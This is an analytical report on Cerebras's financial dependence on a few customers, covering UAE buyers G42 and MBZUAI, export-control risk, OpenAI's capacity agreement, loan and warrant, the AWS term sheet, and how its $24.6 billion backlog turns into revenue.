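In 2023 and the first half of 2024, a refusal to license exports to the UAE would have stopped none of Cerebras's sales to G42, which supplied more than four fifths of its revenue. The risk is greater for machines that MBZUAI and G42 want installed in the UAE. In 2025, a refusal could have stopped at most $358.4 million in sales, the total for all Cerebras hardware that year, plus the fees for supporting those machines. The actual amount depends on where the buyers installed them. Cerebras obtained export licences for MBZUAI, which suggests that both expected at least some of the machines to go to the UAE.

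If the government refused an export licence, Cerebras might still keep the sale, because the customer could take delivery in the United States, as G42 had done. But a customer that wants its data and computing power under its own country's control might not accept that. Cerebras also warns that buyers may turn to suppliers that can get licences more easily, including Chinese ones. If the government revoked a licence after the machines were built, Cerebras would have to place them elsewhere.

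Future rules could also restrict the use of machines in the United States. The 2026 prospectus mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. It also mentions a rule BIS proposed in January 2024, which would make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train large AI models. If Congress passed the bill, a UAE customer might need permission to use a machine it already owned in an American data centre. This would probably be more serious for Cerebras than a refusal to license shipments, because it could prevent the arrangement that made its early sales to G42 possible.

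### Emirati money and war in the Gulf

By 2026 the Commerce Department was presenting Emirati investment as an advantage. In explaining the July rule, it put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion and named AI first among the sectors that benefit. It also promised to "favorably review" export applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the easing and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its possible national security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. The dispute concerned MGX, not Cerebras, but it shows that the easing has opponents in Congress, and a later administration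 could reverse it as quickly as this one reversed the Biden framework.

War also reached the region before Cerebras listed, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Commerce cited the UAE's "key role" in the American operation as a reason for easing export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the rule to the UAE's growing importance to Washington's Iran strategy. The conflict made licences easier for Cerebras to get, but it put customers and deliveries at greater physical risk.

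In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras warned that an escalation in the Middle East could affect it, "especially given our customer concentration and personnel in the United Arab Emirates". It did not identify any shipment that the fighting had delayed or cancelled. Cerebras added that it does not carry enough insurance to cover the resulting losses. If a contract requires delivery or acceptance tests in Abu Dhabi, a closed port or airport could delay the revenue to a later quarter.

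## How MBZUAI replaced G42 as the largest customer in 2025

In 2025 MBZUAI's share of Cerebras's revenue rose from less than a tenth to 62 percent, while G42's fell from 85 to 24 percent. Cerebras now had two dominant customers instead of one, but they were related and both in Abu Dhabi. How much this reduced the company's risk depends on whether the two make their buying decisions separately.

### The 86 percent in dollars

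Cerebras publishes the shares as percentages, so the dollar amounts below are estimates based on its total revenue.

| Customer | 2024 share | 2024 revenue | 2025 share | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | under 10% | included in "everyone else" | 62.0% | about $316 million |
| G42 | 85.0% | about $247 million | 24.0% | about $122 million |
| Everyone else | 15.0% | about $44 million | 14.0% | about $71 million |

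The dollar value of G42's purchases fell by half in 2025. Its share of Cerebras's revenue fell by more than half because total revenue grew by 76 percent. MBZUAI's purchases more than made up for the drop. Together, the two institutions bought about $192 million more in 2025 than G42 alone had bought in 2024, which accounts for 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue growth.

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but on the published figures the total UAE share rose slightly, from 85 to 86 percent. The 2024 UAE figure may be too low because Cerebras names only customers that reach 10 percent of revenue. MBZUAI could have contributed up to $29 million that year without being named, in which case the UAE share was as high as 95 percent in 2024 and has since fallen.

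The geographical figures suggest that the UAE share of revenue probably did not fall much in 2025. Cerebras reported $322.2 million of revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa that year, up from $7.6 million in 2024, while revenue from the United States fell from $282.7 million to $187.6 million. Both years' figures are based on billing addresses. The 2025 figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa is only about $6 million more than MBZUAI's purchases, so Cerebras almost certainly bills the university in Abu Dhabi. G42 bought through an American subsidiary, and Cerebras's *Purchase Order* (2023) lists the buyer as G42 Holding US LLC, a Delaware company. If Cerebras also billed MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi in 2024, the university spent at most $7.6 million that year, and the UAE share was between 85 and 88 percent, practically the same as in 2025.

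### Measuring the concentration

A common way to measure customer concentration is to square each customer's share of revenue and add the squares. A company with a single customer scores 1, and one with thousands of small customers scores close to 0. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same concentration.

For 2025, counting MBZUAI and G42 separately gives 0.62² + 0.24², or about 0.44. Counting them as one buyer gives 0.86², or about 0.74. Cerebras's other customers together add little more than 0.01 at most, because none of them reached 10 percent.

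| | 2024 | 2025, two buyers | 2025, one buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer's share | 85% | 62% | 86% |
| Concentration index | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Equivalent number of equal customers | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Cerebras became much less dependent on its largest customer in 2025 if G42 and MBZUAI count as separate buyers, but its dependence did not change if they count as one.

### One buyer or two

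Cerebras classified two of its customers as related to each other under Accounting Standards Codification 850, the rule on related parties, but its footnote doesn't explain why. The rule covers control, as well as influence strong enough that one party might not fully pursue its own interests. Companies mostly use it to disclose dealings with their own owners, directors and affiliates, because the terms may differ from those that unrelated parties would agree to.

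Accounting rules also require a company reporting its largest customers to treat entities it knows to be under common control as a single customer. Cerebras listed MBZUAI and G42 separately, as Customer A and Customer B, so it presumably concluded that they were not under common control. If so, the link is more likely to be significant influence, which is weaker than common control but could still affect what each buys.

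There are good reasons to count MBZUAI and G42 as two buyers. MBZUAI is a university, while G42 is a commercial group with its own cloud business. They place their own orders, and Cerebras holds separate export licences for each. Their purchases also moved in opposite directions in 2025, which is consistent with their being independent customers.

But G42's and MBZUAI's purchases would have changed in the same way if Abu Dhabi had moved part of a single programme from one to the other, and the timing fits that explanation too. According to Cerebras, CFIUS let it and G42 withdraw their notice in March 2025 partly because they had agreed in principle to remove the prices and volumes from G42's $1.43 billion order, which left G42 free to buy less. That same year, MBZUAI, a related institution in the same city, bought large quantities of the same kind of equipment.

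Cerebras discusses both customers under the heading of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country develops and controls for its own purposes. It connects this work to the UAE's national AI strategy for 2031, which includes training a skilled workforce and supporting research. In 2025, MBZUAI spent more than four times as much with Cerebras as all customers outside Abu Dhabi combined. A state-backed university could hardly spend that much without government support, so a cut in Abu Dhabi's AI budget would probably affect both MBZUAI and G42.

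Whether G42 and MBZUAI count as one customer or two depends on the risk. New US restrictions on the UAE, a wider war in the Gulf or a change in Abu Dhabi's spending plans could stop both from buying. If only G42 ran into trouble with the US government or chose another chip supplier, MBZUAI might well keep buying. Its rise to largest customer in 2025, when it replaced G42, is some evidence of this. The shared risks are more serious for Cerebras because it could lose both customers at once, and together they provided most of its 2025 revenue.

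Analysts and journalists have counted G42 and MBZUAI in different ways. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* treats the 86 percent as a single "sovereign risk" arising from two related entities. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* counts "just two customers" and concludes that Cerebras depends on a handful of large projects. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* is the most favourable, listing MBZUAI with OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among the customers whose deals offset the reliance on G42. That is reasonable for OpenAI and Amazon, but MBZUAI is related to G42 and based in the same city, so adding it does little to spread the risk. Sacra also gives MBZUAI's share of 2025 revenue as 78 percent, but that figure is its share of the money customers owed Cerebras.

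### What MBZUAI bought

MBZUAI mainly bought machines to own, which Cerebras calls on-premises hardware and markets to organisations that want full control of their data and equipment. Cerebras's hardware revenue rose by $146.5 million, or 69 percent, in 2025, and the company named demand from MBZUAI as the main reason. Most of the growth came late in the year. Hardware revenue was about $70 million in each of the first two quarters, then $96.8 million in the third and $121.7 million in the fourth.

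MBZUAI and G42 paid for services as well as hardware. Together they supplied about $439 million of revenue, while Cerebras's hardware revenue from all customers was $358.4 million. At least $80 million of their spending must therefore have gone to services, more than half of Cerebras's "cloud and other services" revenue.

The two MBZUAI purchase orders attached to the prospectus, dated 5 November and 30 December 2025, cannot account for all of that year's sales to the university. Even if all of Cerebras's fourth-quarter revenue had come from MBZUAI, the university would still have supplied about $145 million in the first nine months, before it placed either order. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists the two documents as "Purchase Order 10-2025" and "Purchase Order 11-2025". They may be the tenth and eleventh orders of the year, although the numbers could also refer to months. The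 second order came a day before the year ended, so most of its revenue probably belongs to 2026 or later.

It is hard to tell whether MBZUAI paid higher prices than G42, which had received a large discount. Cerebras's gross margin on hardware rose from 35 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, as MBZUAI became the main buyer. But the amount Cerebras set aside for warranty repairs fell from $41.2 million to $21.0 million, even though it sold far more hardware. As a share of hardware revenue, that amount fell by more than the eight percentage points the margin gained, so the higher margin may have little to do with the prices MBZUAI paid.

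Cerebras says its work with MBZUAI and G42 covers model training, inference and computing infrastructure. They have been its vendors and research collaborators as well as its customers. The company expects both to become important buyers of cloud capacity. That would spread the revenue from each contract over a longer period, but Cerebras would have to pay for the machines itself.

### Prepayments and unpaid bills

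MBZUAI, like G42, paid Cerebras large sums in advance. Cerebras's balance of customer deposits fell by $285.9 million in 2025, to about $354 million, as the company delivered machines.

That fall was more than twice G42's purchases for the year. Unless it mostly reflects invoices for services Cerebras had yet to provide, some of the deposits Cerebras held at the end of 2024 must have come from another customer, and MBZUAI is the obvious candidate. If so, the university was already planning large purchases before G42's order lost its fixed volumes in early 2025. That would be some evidence against the idea that MBZUAI simply took over an order G42 had given up, though Abu Dhabi could still have planned both sets of purchases together.

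MBZUAI also owed 77.9 percent of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025. This sounds worse than it is, because the total had shrunk. A rough estimate in dollars goes as follows:

1. At the end of 2024 G42 owed about $125 million, which was 91.0 percent of all unpaid bills. The total was therefore about $137 million.
2. The total fell by $87.0 million during 2025, to about $50 million.
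3. MBZUAI's 77.9 percent of that was about $39 million.

The university owed Cerebras less than a third of what G42 had owed a year earlier, or about six weeks of its purchases at the year's average rate. It accounted for a larger share of Cerebras's unpaid bills than of its revenue, possibly because it paid more slowly than other customers. A simpler explanation is that large invoices from the busy fourth quarter were not yet due.

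Cerebras held about seven times as much in customer deposits as customers owed it in unpaid bills. A customer failing to pay was therefore a smaller risk than a customer asking for its deposit back or declining to make new deposits.

### G42's new shares

On 22 December 2025, Semafor noted that G42, which was buying less from Cerebras, was missing from the company's list of investors. G42 seemed to be leaving as a shareholder too, but the omission does not establish that it had sold the small stake it bought in 2021. It had new shares within about two weeks.

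Cerebras issued G42 a warrant for 1,857,516 non-voting shares at one cent each. The warrant lasted five days and G42 exercised it in full in January 2026, so Cerebras must have issued it between 27 and 31 December 2025. In April 2026 Cerebras issued G42 a second warrant, for 1,655,975 non-voting shares at the same price, and G42 exercised it in full that month. G42 paid about $35,000 in total for shares worth about $650 million at the listing price of $185.

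Cerebras's accounts treat the first warrant as a price reduction for a customer, much like a cash rebate. Cerebras valued it at $82.02 a share, or $152.4 million in total, and will deduct that amount from revenue as it earns the related sales, possibly until October 2031. Accountants call this deduction contra-revenue. If the warrant had been compensation for the share purchase that G42 never completed, Cerebras would probably have recorded an immediate expense instead. The 2025 accounts include no value for the April warrant because it came after they had closed.

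Cerebras classed $60.9 million of the $152.4 million as a current asset, meaning it expected to deduct about 40 percent of the total during 2026. If the related sales are to G42, as seems likely, the deduction could greatly reduce G42's reported share of revenue. For example, if G42 bought the same $122 million of products and services in 2026 as in 2025, Cerebras would collect $122 million but report only about $61 million as revenue, before any deduction for the second warrant. G42's purchases would appear to have halved again even though they had not changed.

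Both warrants were fully vested when Cerebras issued them, so G42 did not have to buy anything more to receive the shares. Amazon and OpenAI receive most of their warrant shares only as they buy or take delivery of more computing capacity. A separate contract may oblige G42 to keep buying, and the October 2031 date suggests a long agreement of some kind, but the only incentive G42 had from the warrants to keep buying was its interest in the share price.

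If G42 kept all the shares from the two warrants, it owned about 1.6 percent of Cerebras after the listing. The $335 million purchase it agreed to in 2024 would have given it more than six times as many shares.

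## What OpenAI agreed to buy and on what terms

OpenAI signed its Master Relationship Agreement with Cerebras on 24 December 2025, days before G42 received the first of its two warrants. OpenAI promised to buy computing capacity for several years and lent Cerebras $1.0 billion to help build it. Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant that could give it about 13 percent of the company.

### Firm and optional capacity

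Cerebras says OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity and may buy a further 1.25 gigawatts, for a total of up to 2 gigawatts.

| | Firm | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 750 megawatts | 1,250 megawatts |
| Obligation | Cerebras must deliver and OpenAI must buy | OpenAI decides whether to buy |
| Delivery | In stages, 2026 to 2028 | In stages, by the end of 2030 |
| Delivery dates | Fixed in the agreement | The companies have yet to agree them |

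Each stage lasts three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to at most five. The first stages could expire in early 2029, while one delivered at the end of 2028 could run until the end of 2033. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports a pace of 250 megawatts a year. For comparison, Cerebras was trying to secure 40 megawatts in Abu Dhabi two months before it signed with OpenAI.

OpenAI starts paying for each stage when Cerebras delivers it, on take-or-pay terms. It also reimburses some data-centre costs. Cerebras counts these reimbursements as revenue but makes no profit on them, which lowers its gross margin. If Cerebras charged $100 for capacity that cost $60 to provide, its gross margin would be 40 percent. If OpenAI also reimbursed $20 of data-centre costs, Cerebras would still make $40, but on revenue of $120, so its margin would fall to 33 percent.

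Cerebras began delivering capacity on 23 January 2026. On 12 February OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras machines. The agreement also provides for joint engineering, so that OpenAI can design models for the hardware and Cerebras can design hardware for the models. This could make it harder for OpenAI to switch suppliers, although Codex-Spark was only a few months old when Cerebras listed.

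### How the value grew from $10 billion to more than $20 billion

OpenAI and Cerebras announced the deal on 14 January 2026 without disclosing its price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited people familiar with the deal who put its value at more than $10 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) cited a similar figure from the Wall Street Journal and described the purchase as "up to" 750 megawatts, which made a firm commitment sound like a maximum.

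In April, The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* reported the higher figure and said OpenAI would receive an equity stake. Cerebras's founders also wrote in the prospectus that the deal they had announced in January was worth more than $20 billion.

The firm capacity was 750 megawatts in both January and April, so the increase did not come from added capacity. Cerebras has not explained it. The January figure came from anonymous sources and was only a minimum, so it may have been too low. The later figure may also include items the earlier one left out, such as the data-centre reimbursements.

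At $20 billion, OpenAI would pay about $26.7 million per megawatt, or between $6.7 million and $8.9 million per megawatt for each year of a three- or four-year term. At the same price, the optional capacity would cost another $33 billion, but this is only a rough estimate because Cerebras has not published a price for the option.

### The $1.0 billion loan

OpenAI made the loan under a secured promissory note dated 5 January 2026, according to BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*. Cerebras can use the money for engineering, manufacturing and data centres.

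The loan carries 6 percent interest. Repayment works as follows:

1. Cerebras starts repaying after it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts.
2. It then pays equal instalments over three years, and must finish by 31 December 2032. It can repay early without a penalty.
3. It can pay in cash, or by supplying computing capacity, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in kind.

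Interest on the full balance comes to about $60 million a year. If Cerebras finished the first 250 megawatts at the end of 2026 and repaid the loan over the following three years, it would owe roughly $150 million in total interest. It could avoid the interest by repaying in capacity, but OpenAI would then receive about $1.0 billion of capacity without paying new cash. The loan would in effect have been an advance payment, much like the deposits from G42 and MBZUAI.

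### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy 33,445,026 Class N shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. Class N shares have no votes, but each can convert into a Class A share, which has one vote. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in parts, which is called vesting. The table values each part at the listing price of $185 per share.

| What makes the shares vest | Shares | Value at $185 |
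|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the loan (January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever comes first | 5,574,171 | $1,031 million |
| Agreed delivery dates for capacity arrive, up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | $4,331 million |
| **Total** | **33,445,026** | **$6,187 million** |

The full warrant covers shares equal to 15.5 percent of the 215,228,541 that Cerebras expected to have outstanding after the listing. Issuing the new shares would increase that total, so OpenAI would own about 13.4 percent of the enlarged company, before counting employees' stock options and other awards.

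When the companies signed the agreement, a market value of $40 billion was about five times the value investors had put on Cerebras in September 2025. When Cerebras listed, those 215.2 million shares were worth $39.8 billion at $185 each, just short of the condition. The test uses a 30-day average price, so a single day above $40 billion would not satisfy it. BamSEC gives a market value of $43.3 billion on 5 June 2026, three weeks after trading began, so the shares tied to this condition probably vested soon afterwards.

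OpenAI will receive the full warrant only if it buys all 2 gigawatts. If it bought only the 750 megawatts it has committed to, and the delivery-linked shares vested in proportion to capacity, it would receive about 18.8 million shares, worth $3.5 billion at the listing price. The actual vesting schedule may not be proportional.

The warrant expires on 24 December 2035 or five business days after OpenAI no longer has any binding purchase commitments or payments due under the agreement, whichever comes first. OpenAI has little reason to prolong the contract just to keep its right to vested shares, because it can buy them at any time for almost nothing.

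### What could end or shrink the deal

OpenAI can terminate all or part of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late or if the service falls far enough below the agreed standard. For smaller service failures, Cerebras may owe OpenAI service credits, refunds or damages. Each stage of delivery has a deadline, and Cerebras must spread the capacity over a specified number of data centres, each above a minimum size, unless the two companies agree otherwise.

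Late delivery is probably the greater danger, because Cerebras depends on other companies to meet its deadlines. It buys its wafers and most components through individual purchase orders, with no guaranteed volumes. It also relies on landlords to finish data centres with enough power and liquid cooling. Cerebras says it has had disputes with data-centre providers and that late or faulty buildings have already cost it money.

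The take-or-pay terms protect Cerebras once it has delivered the capacity, but not if it misses the delivery date. Cerebras does not describe any right for OpenAI to cancel simply because it needs less computing. But a supplier has little leverage over a customer that accounts for most of its future revenue. If OpenAI ran short of money or changed its plans, Cerebras might accept a smaller or slower purchase rather than sue. G42's $1.43 billion commitment is a precedent, since Cerebras agreed to end it after G42 had bought only part of what it promised.

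A termination would also leave Cerebras with costs that the lost revenue was meant to cover. Its data-centre leases generally last longer than its customer contracts, allow few early exits and often impose substantial damages. Cerebras would have to quickly find others to use the capacity, or pay for data centres it wasn't using.

Cerebras might also have to repay the loan immediately, with interest, if the agreement ended for any reason except a serious breach that OpenAI had failed to correct. OpenAI could take control of the loan money still in the account by telling the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions. Other events, which Cerebras does not list, have the same effect even if the agreement continues.

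At the end of 2025 Cerebras had about $1.1 billion in unrestricted cash and marketable securities, so a sudden demand for $1.0 billion would have been a serious threat. The listing raised about $5.55 billion, which made that threat much smaller. After that, losing OpenAI's future payments would have hurt Cerebras more in a termination than the $1.0 billion demand.

### Exclusivity and other customers

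The clause that bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to OpenAI's named competitors can also cover joint work and support. Cerebras does not identify the competitors when it describes the clause, but it warns that such terms could keep it from doing business with major technology companies leading the AI industry.

Very few companies could place an order large enough to balance OpenAI's, and most of them develop AI models themselves. A rule excluding even a few of OpenAI's rivals could therefore remove much of the market for orders of hundreds of megawatts. Cerebras can still sell to drug companies, software firms and governments, but it would need many such customers to match one order from a leading AI developer.

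Cerebras must use its limited supply of wafers and data-centre space to meet OpenAI's deadlines or risk losing the contract, so in 2026 and 2027 it might have had little capacity left for another very large customer even without the exclusivity clause. The clause would matter more later, once Cerebras had expanded production and needed new buyers as stages of the OpenAI contract expired.

### Whether the two companies are financing each other

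OpenAI is Cerebras's customer, its lender and potentially one of its largest shareholders. Critics call such deals circular because each company's money or shares help the other report bigger orders or a higher value. The Information made this complaint in the title of an article published the week of the listing, *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*.

The complaint has some merit here. OpenAI's order raised investors' expectations for Cerebras, and a higher share price made OpenAI's warrant more valuable. At the listing price, the shares that OpenAI earned just by making the loan were worth $825 million on paper, more than four fifths of the $1.0 billion it lent, and Cerebras still owed it the full amount. SiliconANGLE noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also an early personal investor in Cerebras. His investment is a reason to ask how hard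 the two sides bargained, but it is not evidence that the terms were unfair.

The loan is the less worrying part of the arrangement because the customer, OpenAI, lent money to the supplier, Cerebras. Investors usually worry about the reverse, vendor financing, in which a supplier lends customers money to buy its products and may report sales to customers who could not otherwise afford them. The loan is also only about 5 percent of the $20 billion contract, so even if Cerebras repaid it entirely in capacity, OpenAI would still have to pay for the rest.

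The warrant is better understood as a discount paid in shares, and its size depends on how much OpenAI buys:

| OpenAI buys | Approximate price | Warrant shares at $185 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 megawatts | $20 billion | $3.5 billion | 17% |
| 2 gigawatts | $53 billion | $6.2 billion | 12% |

These estimates assume a constant price per megawatt and vesting in proportion to capacity. They also depend on Cerebras's share price, so OpenAI's discount would shrink if the shares fell.

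Cerebras must deduct the value of OpenAI's warrant from revenue, as it must with G42's, and it expected to start such deductions in the first quarter of 2026. The deduction will probably reflect what the shares were worth when Cerebras issued the warrant. Cerebras used a value of $82.02 a share for G42's first warrant, which it issued within a week of OpenAI's. At that value, OpenAI's full warrant would be worth about $2.7 billion, less than half its value at the listing price. Whatever the deduction, other shareholders bear the warrant's full cost because their stakes in the company shrink.

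One argument for the deal is that Cerebras needed money to build capacity before it could earn revenue, and few lenders understand its machines as well as OpenAI does. The loan and shares also give OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, because if Cerebras failed, OpenAI could lose money as a lender and shareholder as well as the capacity it was counting on.

This defence works well for the loan and for the 70 percent of the warrant that depends on delivery dates, but less well for the other 30 percent, which OpenAI could earn without taking any capacity. OpenAI can also require Cerebras to register the shares for resale, and would have less interest in Cerebras's performance after selling them. If OpenAI ran out of money, a shared interest would not help it pay its bills, and its Cerebras shares would probably lose value at the same time because their price depends partly on OpenAI's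 orders.

The loan and warrant look like an expensive way to win a very large customer. There is little sign that they created artificial demand, because OpenAI must pay for most of the capacity with money that does not come from Cerebras. But the arrangement ties Cerebras's revenue, debt and share price to the same customer.

### The Amazon term sheet

Under the March 2026 term sheet, Amazon Web Services (AWS) would become the first big cloud company to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres. According to Futurum Group, Amazon's Trainium3 chips would handle the "prefill" stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request, and Cerebras's machines would handle "decode", in which it produces the answer. Cerebras expects the combination to produce five times as many tokens from the same amount of hardware.

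Some of the terms already bind the companies:

- **An initial lease** of Cerebras machines, lasting several years.
- **Pricing, exclusivity and other protections** in AWS's favour.
- **Minimum capacity**, which Cerebras has committed to make available to AWS.
- **A warrant** for AWS, which Cerebras must issue.

Cerebras describes the minimum capacity as its own commitment to AWS, not as a promise by AWS to buy. The initial lease is therefore the only purchase Cerebras presents as firm, and it has not disclosed the lease's size. Cerebras also warned that the two companies might not agree on the final contracts.

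The AWS warrant covers 2,696,678 Class N shares, or about 1.3 percent of the shares outstanding after the listing. AWS must pay $100 for each, well above the $82.02 at which Cerebras valued such shares in December 2025. The shares vest mainly if AWS buys far more than the initial lease covers, although certain other events can also trigger vesting. The table compares the value of the warrants Cerebras gave its three big customers, minus what each must pay for the shares.

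| Customer | Shares | Price per share | Net value at $185 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33,445,026 | $0.00001 | $6,187 million | Make the loan and buy up to 2 gigawatts |
| G42 (two warrants) | 3,513,491 | $0.01 | $650 million | None |
| AWS | 2,696,678 | $100 | $229 million | Buy well beyond the initial lease |

AWS negotiated a much smaller reward than OpenAI did, and its warrant is worth exercising only if the share price stays above $100. These terms are better for Cerebras's other shareholders, because AWS gains little unless it buys a lot and the shares hold their value.

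AWS could also reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI in a way that another AI developer could not, since it would resell the capacity to many businesses. But AWS's exclusivity terms add to the restrictions Cerebras accepted from OpenAI. Cerebras must also supply AWS's minimum capacity while building 750 megawatts for OpenAI, which can terminate its agreement if deliveries are late.

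## The $24.6 billion backlog and when it becomes revenue

Cerebras reported a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, mainly because of its agreement with OpenAI. The backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is not cash in hand or a forecast of total sales.

### What the figure counts

Cerebras calculates its backlog by adding up the price it expects to receive under each contract and subtracting the revenue it has already recorded. At the end of 2025, it had invoiced $166.9 million for goods and services it still owed under firm contracts, less than 1 percent of the backlog.

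| Item at the end of 2025 | In the backlog? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's firm 750 megawatts | Yes |
| Data-centre costs OpenAI reimburses, first 250 megawatts | Yes |
| The same costs for the other 500 megawatts | No |
| OpenAI's option on a further 1.25 gigawatts | No, because OpenAI has not agreed to buy it |
| Contracts lasting one year or less | No |
| Future pay-as-you-go use | No, because the customer has made no commitment |
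| Amazon's term sheet | No, because the companies signed it in March 2026 |

The reimbursed costs include rent, power, security and alterations to buildings. Cerebras leaves these costs out of the backlog beyond the first 250 megawatts because they are large and depend on factors outside its control. Revenue from OpenAI's firm order should therefore exceed the backlog amount.

Cerebras has almost certainly already deducted the value of OpenAI's warrant from the $24.6 billion backlog, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Its policy is to reduce a contract's price by the value of any warrant shares the customer will probably earn, and its notes list the backlog among the few disclosures the warrant affected. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected OpenAI to earn the shares tied to the loan, to the market-value or fee condition, and to the firm capacity, but not those tied to the option.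 It valued the shares at $82.02 each, as it did G42's, so those it expected OpenAI to earn are worth about $1.5 billion if the delivery-linked shares are spread evenly over 2 gigawatts.

The backlog can also exclude a large hardware order because the contract lasts less than a year. This probably applies to some of MBZUAI's purchases, so the backlog is a poor guide to near-term revenue from the UAE.

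Some of the backlog will also not turn into new cash. Cerebras expects to keep repaying OpenAI's $1.0 billion loan with credits against OpenAI's bills, according to its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). It had credited $21.6 million this way by the end of March.

Cerebras is in effect repaying the loan with services, so accounting rules treat the money partly as an early payment that earns interest. Cerebras records the interest as an expense and adds the same amount to the revenue it will book later. In the first quarter, the interest was $18.9 million, more than the $16.9 million of revenue Cerebras booked from OpenAI.

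### The schedule in dollars

Cerebras expected to book about 15 percent of the backlog in 2026 and 2027, 43 percent in 2028 and 2029, and the remainder later.

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount | Average per year | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.6 |
| 2028–2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion | $5.3 billion | 10.4 |
| After 2029 | 42% | $10.3 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

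The yearly multiples are more useful than the total, which is about 48 times 2025 revenue, but they still require very fast growth, most of it after 2026. In June 2026, the consensus analyst estimate for that year's adjusted revenue was $832 million (Kansal, 2026). Even if all of that came from the backlog, Cerebras would still have about $2.9 billion to book in 2027.

The same analysts forecast revenue of $19.7 billion by 2030, nearly twice the $10.3 billion of backlog scheduled for all the years after 2029. At least $9.4 billion of that year's revenue would therefore have to come from outside the backlog, such as from new customers, OpenAI's option or reimbursements. The gap is probably larger, because the $10.3 billion will be spread over several years.

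### How much of it comes from OpenAI

Press reports often treat the backlog as mostly one contract. Tom's Hardware, for example, described it as including "the $20 billion OpenAI deal". In its accounts, Cerebras attributes "a significant amount" of the backlog to OpenAI but gives no figure for any customer. In their letter, the founders put the deal at more than $20 billion.

If the full $20 billion is in the backlog, OpenAI accounts for 81 percent of it and everyone else for at most $4.6 billion. But the founders may have measured the deal differently from the accountants, and the table shows how much difference this could make.

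| Assumption | OpenAI's part | OpenAI's share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion counts in full | $20.0 billion | 81% | $4.6 billion |
| $20 billion is before the warrant deduction | $18.5 billion | 75% | $6.1 billion |
| The deal is worth $22 billion and counts in full | $22.0 billion | 89% | $2.6 billion |

OpenAI's share could be lower still if the founders' figure included reimbursed costs for all 750 megawatts, so "about four fifths" is a reasonable estimate but not a guaranteed minimum.

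The timing of the revenue gives some further support for a high OpenAI share. If Cerebras delivered the 750 megawatts steadily from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, and each part ran for four years, it would earn 17 percent of the contract's revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined, 46 percent in 2028 and 2029, and the rest later. This is close to the schedule for the whole backlog. If the backlog included a lot of hardware for Abu Dhabi, more of the revenue would fall in the first two years, unless OpenAI's deliveries were concentrated towards the end of the delivery period.

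Cerebras does not disclose how much of the remaining $4.6 billion belongs to G42 and MBZUAI. Some of it is probably support for machines they already own, since support contracts run for up to five years. The accounting for G42's warrants suggests that it may also have a long-term commitment. But the two institutions bought about $439 million of products and services in 2025, and at that rate $4.6 billion would cover more than ten years of purchases.

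Most of the backlog comes from OpenAI, although other customers could account for several billion dollars. OpenAI may not immediately replace the UAE as the main source of revenue, because revenue from its contract builds up slowly, while hardware sales to Abu Dhabi bring in revenue at once.

### One delivery stage, from lease to revenue

Cerebras has not published the size, price or date of each OpenAI delivery. As an illustration, take a stage of 100 megawatts due on 1 January 2027 with a four-year term. At the $26.7 million per megawatt implied by a $20 billion contract, OpenAI would pay $2.67 billion, or $667 million a year. The stage would go as follows:

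1. **Cerebras secures a building.** It signs a lease and may have to give the landlord a bank guarantee. In April 2026 it arranged a credit line of $250 million that it could at first use only for such guarantees.
2. **It builds the machines.** Cerebras buys wafers and components and pays outside companies for some of the assembly and testing. It keeps ownership, so the machines count as its own equipment and produce no revenue yet.
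3. **It installs them.** The building needs power and cooling before the machines can run.
4. **It delivers the capacity.** OpenAI starts paying, and Cerebras books the revenue day by day over four years.

OpenAI has some choice over how it takes the capacity. If it bought the machines outright, Cerebras would probably book the hardware revenue at delivery instead of spreading it over the contract term.

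Now suppose the building is six months late and the four-year term starts on 1 July 2027. The next table shows OpenAI's bills and the revenue Cerebras would report after the deduction for the warrant (contra-revenue). It spreads the $1.5 billion warrant value evenly over 750 megawatts, which makes the deduction about $51 million a year for this stage. It leaves out reimbursed costs and the interest adjustment.

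| Year | Billed, on time | Reported, on time | Billed, six months late | Reported, six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $667 million | $615 million | $333 million | $308 million |
| 2028, 2029 and 2030, each | $667 million | $615 million | $667 million | $615 million |
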